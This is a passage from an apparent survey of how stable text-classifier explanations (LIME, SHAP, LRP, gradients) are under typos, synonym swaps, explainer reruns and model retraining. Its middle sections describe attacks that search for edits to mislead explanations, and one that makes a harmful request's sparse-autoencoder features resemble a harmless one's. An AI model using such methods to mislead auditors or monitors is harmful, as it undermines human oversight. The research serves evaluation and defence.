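Ties could produce that pattern. Suppose a model is so confident about the complaint that the program records 1.000 for the full text and all eleven shortened versions. Every word scores zero, and a rule that breaks ties from the left picks "I" both before and after a typo in "charged". Even deleting "I" causes no flip, because "was" moves into the same position. The flip rate is zero, but the explanation is as uninformative as one from an explainer that never uses the model. Top-five overlap has the same weakness.

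Zhang and colleagues break ties between word scores by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so that arbitrary ordering doesn't make explanations look unstable. The rule can also make explanations look too stable, but only when scores tie exactly. If the scores are tiny but different, an edit could easily change the ranking. How much the rule overstates stability therefore depends on how precisely the program records probabilities and how often scores tie, and the paper reports neither.

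Word scores fall near zero when the text contains several words that are each sufficient for the decision, like "charged" and "bill" in the complaint. High confidence alone doesn't make the scores zero. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes two short Portuguese commands. The model classified one with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any single word left the decision unchanged. It classified the other with a probability of 0.997, and one word, "horária", accounted for 0.995 of that.

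A score near zero can also be accurate. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) discusses a case in which leave-one-out would not highlight the word "Broncos", and attributes this to the model giving the word too little importance. The problem arises when a program ranks eleven words whose near-zero scores are all accurate.

Breaking ties at random would expose the problem, because with eleven tied words the top word would change in 91% of comparisons. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) broke ties this way when it tested explanations of ChatGPT's film-review ratings. But random tie-breaking would also make a confident model look erratic, so counting ties separately would be better.

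Zhang and colleagues recognise that very high confidence might explain their result. But their control removes only cases in which the label changed, and a model with tied scores would nearly always keep its label. To rule out this explanation, they would need to exclude ties or compare the models on texts where the models have similar confidence.

### What the unchanged-label control shows

The question is whether a model's reasons stay the same when its label is unchanged. The control shows that the flips are not merely a consequence of changed labels. It hardly affects the encoders' rates because it removes almost none of their cases.

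Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested this with a model whose reasons are partly visible. One component selects about a fifth of the words in a film-review excerpt, and another classifies the excerpt from those words alone. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but completely changed the selection, in which case a good explanation should change too. They found such swaps for 31.8% of the excerpts when changing 10% of the words, and for 50.5% when changing 20%.

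Ju and colleagues looked for the most disruptive swaps, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary typo has this effect. They do show that an unchanged label is too weak a condition. A stricter control would also require the confidence to stay within a few percentage points, although even that would not guarantee the same reasons for the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the instability came from leave-one-out. On 180 SST-2 cases with BERT, LIME had a flip rate of 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out. They take this as evidence that encoders are inherently unstable. But they didn't run LIME on a decoder, and some of LIME's flips probably come from its random sampling.

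### Studies that compare explanation methods

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six explanation methods on five encoders, using film reviews and tweets. Attention visualisation, which displays the model's attention weights as word scores, scored best on both robustness and consistency. These weights control how much each word's representation draws on other words.

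The robustness measure is the average change in a word's score after an edit, so lower is better. On film reviews, attention visualisation scored 0.002 to 0.007 and LIME 0.006 to 0.009. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the model's layers, scored 0.32 to 0.91. These results depend on each method's scale, so expressing LIME's word scores as percentages would make it look 100 times less robust without changing the explanation.

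Attention weights normally add up to 1. If attention visualisation keeps that scale, the average change per word in a 200-word review can't exceed 2/200 = 0.01, even if all the weight moves to different words. All its scores on film reviews are below that limit. Scale doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the limit for a 12-word tweet is 0.17 and the method still scored only 0.001 to 0.005 on tweets.

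The consistency result for attention visualisation is circular. Mersha and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting points. For each text, they measured the distance between the two models' attention weights and the distance between their explanations, then calculated the correlation between these distances. Attention visualisation uses the attention weights as its explanations, so its score of 0.9999 on every model was almost guaranteed. Mersha and colleagues describe this as identical explanations across all texts and models, but a correlation can't show that. If the explanations were identical, every distance would be zero and there would be no correlation to calculate.

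Attention visualisation did badly on their other measures. On film reviews with DeBERTa, the largest model, it scored 0.07 for agreement with human rankings of the important words, against 0.97 for LIME. It also gave similar explanations for opposite labels, scoring 0.04 for telling them apart, against 0.94 for LRP. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, with integrated gradients in place of two other gradient methods. When they combined all four measures, attention visualisation came last on every model.

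All six methods were less robust on DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters, than on TinyBERT, with 14.5 million, the opposite of the trend in decoders. SHAP's average change on film reviews rose from 0.036 on TinyBERT to 0.214 on DeBERTa. But the two encoders come from different families, and a larger model might simply produce larger scores. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) avoided mixing families by using four sizes of one model. The larger versions were more accurate, but their explanations agreed no better with human ones. The study measured plausibility and faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether size affects stability.

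### The Explanation Stability Score

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three encoders using only SHAP. Its Explanation Stability Score averages the cosine similarity of word scores between different texts with the same label, not between a text and its edited version. Good explanations may therefore get a low score. For example, "I was charged twice" and "My invoice is wrong" both belong in billing, but good explanations of them would highlight different words.

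On the SST-2 test texts, RoBERTa scored 0.200, BERT 0.110 and DistilBERT 0.006. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered RoBERTa's score to 0.179 and BERT's to 0.095. The lower scores mean that the explanations of different texts became less alike, but they don't show how much the explanation of any one text changed.

When words were replaced with synonyms, DistilBERT's score fell by 13 to 23% across the two collections, compared with 10 to 14% for BERT and 9 to 10% for RoBERTa. These figures contradict Sakib and colleagues' conclusion that DistilBERT's explanations held up better. DistilBERT's falls look small in absolute terms only because its scores were close to zero to begin with.

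RoBERTa had the highest stability score, but masking the five words SHAP ranked highest lowered its confidence by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 to 2.5 points for BERT. If these figures are right, SHAP's explanations were most consistent for the model whose confidence depended least on the highlighted words.

### Earlier evidence on noise

Marjanović and colleagues had already compared four gradient methods on three encoders and two decoders, with 110 to 350 million parameters. They changed 5% of the words and calculated the correlation between the old and new scores. Integrated gradients was the most stable method on the encoders. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. A ranking of models by stability may therefore depend on the explanation method.

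Here too, scores could be stable without being good. SmoothGrad's scores stayed fairly stable on both decoders even after half the words had changed, but they had agreed poorly with human annotations from the start.

The study mainly aimed to find out whether a model's uncertainty indicates a poor explanation. Greater uncertainty went with slightly worse agreement with human annotations on SST-2, but with better agreement on posts labelled for hate speech, with correlations of up to 0.57. This is a reason for caution about Ju and colleagues' suggested remedy of excluding predictions with low confidence. Doing so might make the model's reasoning more stable, but it could also remove some of the most plausible explanations.

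Marjanović and colleagues also found that the edits that changed the word scores most tended to reduce accuracy most. They suggest that a sudden change in an explanation could warn that the model is performing poorly, even when the correct label is unknown.

### Where the results can be compared

In the two studies that tried several kinds of edit, replacing words with synonyms changed word scores less than harsher edits such as deleting or masking words. This may be partly because synonyms are hard to find. Marjanović and colleagues could replace only 16 to 18% of the words in two of their collections.

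The two studies introduced typos at different rates, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Marjanović and colleagues put one wrong character in each of 5% of the words, and these keyboard slips were among the mildest edits they tested. Zhang and colleagues changed 5 to 20% of all characters, and the encoders' top word changed in roughly 62% of cases.

The measures differ even more. Suppose a typo in "twice" changes the complaint's score for "charged" from 0.30 to 0.29 and its score for "bill" from 0.29 to 0.30, while "refund" stays at 0.10 and the other eight words stay at zero.

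| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the top word changed | Yes, so it counts as a full flip |
| Mersha and colleagues | Average change in a word's score | 0.0018, close to the best in their study |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Correlation between old and new scores | 0.999, almost perfect |
| Sakib and colleagues | Similarity to other texts with the same label | Not defined for a single text |

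No formula converts one of these results into another, so the opposite trends with model size could both be real. In a larger model, the top word might change less often while the scores themselves change more.

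## Edits chosen to change the explanation, and guarantees against them

Tests with random typos measure how an explanation behaves on average, and they can easily miss a rare edit that changes it completely. Suppose ten words in a complaint each have five usable synonyms. Counting the original words, that makes 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible wordings. If one in a million of them gives a completely different explanation, a test that tries 18 random wordings has almost no chance of finding one. A search is more likely to find one because it keeps the edits that change the explanation most and builds on them.

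Rare edits matter most when someone has a reason to look for them. A person who posts abuse online could word it so that the explanation draws a moderator's attention to harmless words. Even without an attacker, a company handling millions of complaints will receive a few with such wording by chance.

Sarpong and Commey give a geometric reason why these edits exist for gradient explanations. They consider networks whose output is piecewise linear, meaning its graph is made of straight segments joined at corners. The gradient is the slope of a segment, and it jumps at each corner while the output does not. If the slope is 1 below an input of 2 and 5 above it, moving the input from 1.99 to 2.01 raises the output by only 0.06 but makes the gradient five times as large. Text can't change by such small amounts, and many language models have smooth curves in place of corners, so the argument shows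 how the problem can arise but not how often it does in text.

### The search problem

In their 2023 study, Burger and colleagues set out the search as an optimisation problem. Given a text x, a classifier f and an explainer E, find the edited text x′ that minimises the similarity

S(E(x), E(x′)),

subject to four conditions:

- The label stays the same: f(x′) = f(x).
- The meaning stays close: a separate similarity score for the two texts is at least δ.
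- The edit replaces at most a share ε of the words.
- The top k words of the original explanation still appear somewhere in the new one.

Without the last condition, the search could simply replace the most important word, which would force the explanation to change.

The conditions don't require the model to keep the same reasons for its label, and the swaps that Ju and colleagues found show that those reasons can change. A successful attack therefore shows that the explanation changed, but not whether the explainer or the model caused the change.

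### XAIFooler

Burger and colleagues' algorithm, XAIFooler, attacks LIME in four steps:

1. Run LIME on the original text and set aside the top k words, along with common words such as "the". In the experiments, k was five for film reviews, three for descriptions of symptoms and two for tweets.
2. Delete each remaining word in turn, and rank these words by how much the prediction changes.
3. Go down the ranking. For each word, list replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, run LIME on each resulting text, and keep the replacement that lowers the similarity most without breaking a condition.
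4. Stop when the words or the permitted edits run out.

The similarity measure is rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top words. The study's main text limits replacements to 10% of the words, with a minimum allowance of three, while an appendix gives the limit as 20%. In an 11-word tweet, three replacements change 27% of the words. The search is slow, averaging three to seven minutes per tweet depending on the classifier, and nearly all of that time is spent running LIME.

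In one example, a patient describes a skin rash that gets worse in winter, a need to moisturise regularly, and joint pain. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers, but the word "joint" fell from third to eleventh place in LIME's ranking. A doctor might well want to know what led to this odd diagnosis for a rash and joint pain, but after the edits would no longer see "joint" near the top.

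### How much of the change comes from the edits

LIME's own randomness may have caused part of that fall. When Burger and colleagues changed only the number of samples LIME drew, similarity to the default explanation fell as low as 67.3% for film reviews. Longer texts generally need more samples, and film-review explanations varied most when LIME drew fewer than 4,000. An earlier attack on LIME used only 500 samples, so some of the instability in its results probably came from LIME itself.

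The next table shows how many of the top words stayed in the top k for the DistilBERT classifier. Random swaps replace randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms.

| Texts | Top words compared | After a rerun | After random swaps | After XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Tweets | 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

On tweets, random swaps displaced almost as many words as the search did, although they also changed the meaning more.

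Burger and colleagues report that, across DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, the attack increased rank changes by 128% over the baseline and the loss of rank correlation by 101%. A user would see a smaller change in the list than these figures suggest. In the same experiments, 85% of the top k words stayed in the top k after a rerun, compared with 73% after the attack.

Even the 12-point difference may overstate the edits' effect, because the search can select low similarities that arise from LIME's randomness. XAIFooler runs LIME on many candidate texts and returns the explanation with the lowest similarity. Suppose the edits have no effect, and the similarity between LIME runs is normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 50 runs would then average about 0.69. A fair comparison would take the lowest of 50 reruns on the unedited text, or rerun LIME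 on the final edited text. Burger and colleagues don't say whether they did either.

One of the XAIFooler examples has a different problem. In a hateful tweet, XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", which the tweet already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so the score for "thinking" then covered two places in the tweet instead of one. The words "liberals" and "israeli" each moved down only one place.

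### Whether the edits keep the meaning

The attacks rely on automatic checks of meaning, which let through some poor edits. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) gives several examples. In a patient's account of headaches, one search changed "having" to "assuming" and "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". In another patient's account, the same search changed the location of a rash from the knees to the hips. The edited sentence is fluent and passes every check, but it describes a different symptom, so a different explanation would be reasonable.

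Burger and Walter also tested whether XAIFooler's kind of search comes close to the worst case. The search is greedy: it settles each replacement before trying the next and never goes back, so it can miss two swaps that work only in combination. Their alternative, a genetic algorithm, starts with ten edited versions of the text and keeps the five that change the explanation most. It then creates new versions by joining the start of one to the end of another and replacing more words, for up to ten rounds.

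On the symptom texts, with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, the greedy search pushed similarity below 30% in 9% of cases and the genetic algorithm in 45%. But on tweets, with the plain Jaccard index and a threshold of 50%, the greedy search succeeded in 85% of cases and the genetic algorithm in 82%. Each figure comes from about 20 texts, so small differences mean little. The genetic algorithm took about 250% more time per text. If it used that time to run LIME more often, it had more chances to get a low similarity by luck.

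An explanation isn't shown to be safe when a search fails to change it, since a better search might succeed. Any change a search does find is only a minimum for how far the explanation can move, and its size depends heavily on the chosen measure. Burger and colleagues found that most successes under the Jaccard index disappeared when they gave credit for synonyms.

### Attacks on gradients and attention

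LIME is easy to attack because it is random. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, attacked explanations that are the same on every run: gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights. Their algorithm, TextExplanationFooler, ranks words by how much masking each one changes the explanation, whereas XAIFooler ranks them by how much the prediction changes. Starting with the most influential word, TextExplanationFooler tries up to 15 synonyms and picks the one that moves the word scores furthest from the original without changing the predicted label. Unlike XAIFooler, it can replace the top-scoring words.

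Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five collections of texts. Their attack, which searches for synonym swaps that change the explanation, lowered the correlation between old and new word scores more than random synonym swaps did on every collection, model and explanation method. No model was clearly more robust than the others when the explanations used gradients. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace. The attack was only slightly weaker when they chose the words at random but still searched for the best synonyms.

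Some of these swaps changed the facts, and so did not preserve the meaning. In a news item about a military base in Romania, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The model's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the word scores fell to −0.07. The label should stay the same because the topic is the same with either politician's name, but a reader who knew the story would notice the edit.

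An attacker may not know which model or explanation method a company uses, so Ivankay and colleagues made edits against one combination of model and method and tested them on others. These transferred edits lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, in some cases by roughly 0.4 more with about 10% of the words changed. They lowered it much less than edits made for the target itself.

The researchers also compiled lists of the swaps that had worked most often, such as "movie" to "cinematographic" and "said" to "avowed". Applying a list lowered the correlations too, and it requires no access to any model. A company could probably catch this version of the attack, since few people write "cinematographic" for "movie".

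In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) report that small edits greatly changed the explanations of up to 86% of texts. They applied integrated gradients to a RoBERTa model that classified 872 film-review excerpts with 94% accuracy. An edit counted as a successful attack if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the word scores before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

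The 86% applies only to misspellings, and the attack misspelt the word with the highest score. In one excerpt, "astounding" became "astoumding". If the model can no longer recognise the word that mattered most, it has to rely on other words, and a faithful explanation should change. Attacks using synonyms succeeded for 67.1% of texts, changes of word form (such as a different tense) for 39.5% and deletions for 32.1%. The deletion attack removed the words with the lowest scores, so its lower success rate doesn't show that deletion is a milder edit than misspelling.

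### Larger models

The attacks above all target classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and all except Burger and Walter's date from 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations were more stable in larger models, but they used random edits. An explanation that rarely changes under random edits may still change substantially under a few specific wordings.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for edits that change the explanation in larger models, including Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The explanations were sets of active internal features instead of word scores. The search could replace or add only one token (a word or piece of a word). It used gradients to find promising replacements, then measured how many of the most active features the two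 texts shared.

One version of the attack made the features as different as possible from those of the original text. Another tried to make them resemble those of an unrelated text, for example by giving a harmful request the features of a harmless one. In one case, a single replacement doubled the overlap between the features of two unrelated texts. Li and colleagues report that the attacks worked in most settings without noticeably affecting the model's own internal activity, which suggests that much of the weakness lies in the autoencoder.

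Li and colleagues' search did not require the replacement to be a synonym. They assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence. Some of the changes in features may therefore be correct. The experiment also does not show whether an attack like XAIFooler would succeed against word scores from these models.

### Soft stability

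Since no search can prove that a harmful edit doesn't exist, some researchers look for guarantees. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define one for explanations that select a set of important words. They show the model only those words and record its label, then reveal some of the hidden words and check whether the label changes.

An explanation is *hard stable* at radius r if revealing any r or fewer hidden words leaves the label unchanged. *Soft stability* asks how often the label survives. If α is the set of selected words and f(α) is the label the model gives when it sees only those words, the stability rate is

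τᵣ = Pr[f(α′) = f(α)],

where α′ is a random choice, with equal probability, from all the sets that contain α and at most r more words.

Suppose the explanation for the complaint "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund" is "charged", "bill" and "refund", and the other eight words are hidden. With r = 2, there are 37 sets of words to reveal: one empty set, eight single words and 28 pairs. If the label changes only when "twice" and "want" are both revealed, the stability rate is 36/37, or about 0.97, but the explanation is not hard stable at radius 2.

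Checking every set soon becomes impossible, because an explanation that leaves 150 words hidden has more than a quadrillion ways to reveal ten of them. Jin and colleagues' Stability Certification Algorithm instead estimates the rate from a random sample. For each draw, it picks how many words to reveal, giving each number a probability proportional to how many sets have that size. It then reveals that many hidden words at random, runs the model and records whether the label stayed the same. The estimate τ̂ is the share of the N draws that kept the label. Most draws reveal the maximum number of words or close to it, because large sets far outnumber small ones.

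### How many samples the guarantee needs

Each draw either keeps the label or doesn't, so τ̂ is an average of N independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from the true rate by more than ε:

Pr(|τ̂ − τᵣ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, set 2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ and solve for N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Jin and colleagues allow an error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.1. That gives ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so they need 150 draws. If 141 of the 150 keep the label, the estimate is 0.94, and with at least 90% confidence the true rate is 0.84 or higher. The number of draws doesn't depend on the length of the text or the radius.

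Increasing precision takes many more draws than increasing confidence. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 600 draws, while cutting the failure probability from 10% to 1% takes 265.

Jin and colleagues also use the algorithm to certify hard stability when every draw keeps the label. If more than a fraction ε of the sets changed the label, the chance that all N draws would keep it would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε and δ both at 0.1, 22 draws are enough to bring that chance below 10%. However, this supports only the conclusion that at most 10% of the sets change the label, whereas hard stability requires that none do. In the complaint example, 22 draws would miss the one harmful pair 55% of the time, and the explanation would be certified as hard stable.

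### What the certificate covers

Soft stability measures whether the model's label stays the same as more words appear. It doesn't measure whether the *explanation* would stay the same if the customer wrote "repayment" instead of "refund", which is what XAIFooler tests. An explanation could have a perfect stability rate and still change completely after one synonym swap, because the algorithm never reruns the explainer.

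The definition also compares labels only with the label for the selected words, which may differ from the label for the full text. Under the crude billing rule from the beginning, take "I", "on" and "and" as the explanation. None of these words indicates "billing", so suppose the model returns "other" when given only them. Revealing one more word changes the label only if that word is "charged" or "bill". Seven of the nine possible sets keep the label, so the stability rate is 0.78 even though the explanation doesn't support the model's actual decision. A certificate should therefore come with a check that the selected words produce the original label.

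The words to reveal are drawn at random, so the certificate describes typical additions. Someone who could choose the words would pick "twice" and "want". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

In experiments on image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability rates than gradient methods, and every method had higher rates than a random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart on text, in a test of RoBERTa with 10,653 tweets and explanations that selected a quarter of each tweet.

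### Guarantees that cover every addition

An older method, which Jin and colleagues call MuS, does protect against the worst choice of revealed words, but it changes the model. It makes many copies of the text, keeps each word in a copy with probability λ and averages the model's answers. A word that appears in only a quarter of the copies can change the average probability of any label by at most 0.25. Revealing r words can therefore lower the leading label by at most λr and raise the runner-up by the same amount. The label is safe as long as

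p₁ − p₂ > 2λr,

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the two labels. With λ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, the guarantee covers one revealed word, since 0.85 is more than 0.5 but less than 1.

A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more words but reduces accuracy, because the model receives less of each text. At λ = 0 the model receives no text and gives every input the same label, so its output is perfectly stable but useless. Jin and colleagues found that keeping at least half the words generally raised the soft stability rate with little loss of accuracy, although the worst-case guarantee then covers almost nothing.

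*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) aims to guarantee the attribution itself. It applies to models that answer many copies of a text, each with random words removed, and combine the answers. One defence against prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules works this way. Here too, removing more words has a drawback. When the copies lost 90% of their words, the explanations became less faithful, because deleting an important word hardly affected the combined answer. A company that classifies each complaint by running its model once would have to change that process before it could use this method.

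## Word scores when the explainer is rerun or the model is retrained

Word scores can change even when nobody edits the text. Suppose the complaints company explains the same message on Monday and again on Friday, and the top word changes from "charged" to "bill". If the company used the same model both times, the explainer must involve some randomness, as LIME does when it deletes words at random. If the company retrained the model on Wednesday, the explainer may be working correctly, and the two models may rely on different words. More computation can reduce changes caused by the explainer's randomness, but not those caused by a real difference between the models.

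### Rerunning the explainer

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retraining the model from the effect of rerunning the explainer by giving each its own random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They trained a model five times with different seeds while keeping the explainer's seed the same. Then they kept one trained model and ran SHAP five times with different seeds. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs of explanations per case. The data were tables about borrowers, patients and workers, not texts.

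Much of SHAP's randomness here comes from how it treats a missing value. A credit model can't run without a figure for savings, so to measure what savings contribute, SHAP fills in values from other people's records. Hwang and colleagues used 100 such records and drew a new set for each run. In one case the model refused a loan with high confidence, and SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A rerun on the same model ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

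To judge how large such changes are, Hwang and colleagues made many mildly shuffled copies of a ranking and measured how much the copies differed on average. The table shows how often the top three features of two SHAP runs differed by more than this average. It covers the model with the highest rates, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs above the threshold |
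|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Almost no pairs exceeded the corresponding threshold when they instead measured the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores. Small changes in scores can reorder features that are nearly tied. The top feature often stayed the same, ranking first in 96 to 97% of runs on German Credit and Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, however, it differed in 42.9% of pairs. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations and the explainer could try that many, so the likely cause of this difference is the choice of background records.

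On the two large datasets, rerunning the explainer changed the explanations more than retraining the model did. On the two small ones, retraining usually changed them more, perhaps because models vary more when they learn from few examples. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports a similar result for a breast cancer dataset with 569 records. It counts a pair of features as unstable if their order flipped more than 10% of the time. Across 20 reruns of SHAP on one neural network, 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 trained networks. Using 200 background records instead of 50 reduced the share of pairs that were unstable across reruns from 11% to 4%.

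A change can make SHAP steadier without making it more accurate. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random records with a small set of typical ones, which greatly reduced the variation between runs but also changed what SHAP was measuring. They compared the results with explanations that used all the training records. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the steadier explanations differed from this reference by more than the threshold, compared with 6% of those based on random records.

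These percentages don't measure how much SHAP varies on text. If SHAP replaces each removed word with a fixed placeholder, it doesn't need to draw background records. But it still has to sample combinations of words in all but the shortest texts, so the scores can differ between runs.

### Retraining the model

Researchers at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, avoided the explainer's randomness by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which always gives the same scores for the same model and text. Their early work, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), asked whether training randomness alone could change the explanations of a French news classifier. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, describe the procedure:

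1. Take CamemBERT, a French language model, and train it further to tell news from opinion. Do this 200 times with the same articles and settings, changing only the seed. The seed sets the order of the articles, the starting weights of the final layer, and which neurons the training program temporarily switches off.
2. Keep the 100 most accurate models, after checking that the best and worst of them do not differ significantly in accuracy.
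3. Keep only the texts to which all 100 models give the same label.
4. Run LRP on every model for each of these texts.

The models in step 2 need not be equally accurate. With 1,000 test articles and an accuracy of about 96%, two models 1.2 percentage points apart would still pass. This difference probably matters little, since *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that including less accurate models hardly changed how well explanations agreed, particularly on images.

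Bogaert and colleagues measure agreement by the mean correlation with the mean explanation. If aₛ is the list of word scores from model s, and ā₋ₛ is the average of the lists from all the other models, then for m models

MCWME = (1/m) · Σ corr(aₛ, ā₋ₛ).

Suppose three models explain the complaint "Charged twice, want refund".

| Model | charged | twice | want | refund | Correlation with the average of the other two |
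|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

For model C, the other two average 0.55, 0.15, 0 and 0.30. The mean of the three correlations is 0.64. (Bogaert and colleagues transform the correlations before averaging them, which would give 0.68.)

This measure gives higher scores than comparing the models in pairs, because averaging cancels out some of each model's peculiarities. The average correlation between pairs in the example is 0.54. With 100 equally similar models, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between any two. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in attention, though not in attributions. Pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their training seed agreed at 0.82 on average, while ten reruns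 of one model size agreed at 0.94 with the average of the other nine. A customer receives an explanation from one model, so the correlation between pairs better reflects how much retraining would change that customer's explanation.

Correlation also ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores, so Bogaert and colleagues recommend plotting the spread of each word's scores too. For one 51-word text, they listed the seven highest-scoring words from each of 100 models. Training only the final layer produced lists with ten different words in total, while training the whole model produced lists that together included most of the words in the text.

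### How the task affects agreement

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) built tasks simple enough that the correct explanation is known. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences, each containing either "John" or "James", and trained RoBERTa models to tell the two groups apart. All 100 models they kept were perfectly accurate, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, with a high score only for the name. Shuffling the words in every sentence lowered the agreement slightly.

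They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. LRP can score only words that are present, so it can't show that a missing word determined the class. The explanations for this class still had an MCWME of about 0.7. The highest average scores went to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. An auditor who saw only the 0.7 might conclude that the models had found moderately reliable evidence in the text, but the explanations agreed on words that didn't determine the class.

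Stability differed most between tasks. Loncour and colleagues compared the French news classifier with one that sorted English abstracts into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8% accuracy. They attribute the gap to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. That is plausible, but the abstracts were also less than half as long as the articles, and the two tasks used different languages and models.

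### Models compared with human readers

People who agree on a label may also give different reasons for it. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to classify short newspaper extracts as news or opinion and to highlight the words that led to their choice, using three colours to show how important each word was. The researchers compared the highlighting on ten extracts with LRP scores from 100 CamemBERT models trained with different seeds.

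The human readers agreed more than the models about the most important word, but the models agreed more when the comparison included every word. MCWME for the models was then 0.6 to 0.8 for most news extracts and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. The human readers were slightly more consistent on opinion, where writers use more openly subjective language.

The models may agree partly because LRP often gave high scores to the first and last words of sentences, which the human readers did not do. The choice of extracts favoured the human readers, since the researchers took all ten from the 16 that the first 26 readers had labelled unanimously.

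The two kinds of explanation also had different formats, so Bogaert and colleagues converted the models' scores to the same four levels as the highlighting. The models then agreed more about the top word and less over all words, which brought them closer to the human pattern. The researchers warn that grouping scores creates ties, which can raise a correlation even when the explanations are no more similar.

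Of the models, 57 classified one opinion extract as news and 43 as opinion, although all 42 people classified it as opinion. The highest-scoring words for the two groups of models hardly overlapped, as should happen when the labels differ. "Autorise" ("authorises"), which was inside a quotation, scored highly for the models that chose news, while "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right", scored highly for those that chose opinion.

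Even if the models varied as much as people do, that would not show the variation was harmless. Human readers differ in their knowledge and experience, whereas these models had the same pretraining, articles and settings.

### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, averaged over a whole dataset. They consider three properties of a ranking:

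- It is *faithful* to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it always puts one of two features above the other, with no ties.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than usual. It means only that the ranking matches the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model correctly.

Suppose that two models rank j and k in opposite orders, so that φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). A complete ranking must put either j or k first, and stability requires the same order for both models. Putting j first is unfaithful to f′, and putting k first is unfaithful to f. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

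The proof shows little more than that one fixed order can't match two opposite ones, so its importance depends on whether equally good models really do rank features in opposite orders. Many different models can have about the same error, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts. Caraker and colleagues show that this effect produces opposite rankings when two features are interchangeable. Swapping the roles of the two features in a trained model gives a second model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training method favors neither feature, each order should come up half the time.

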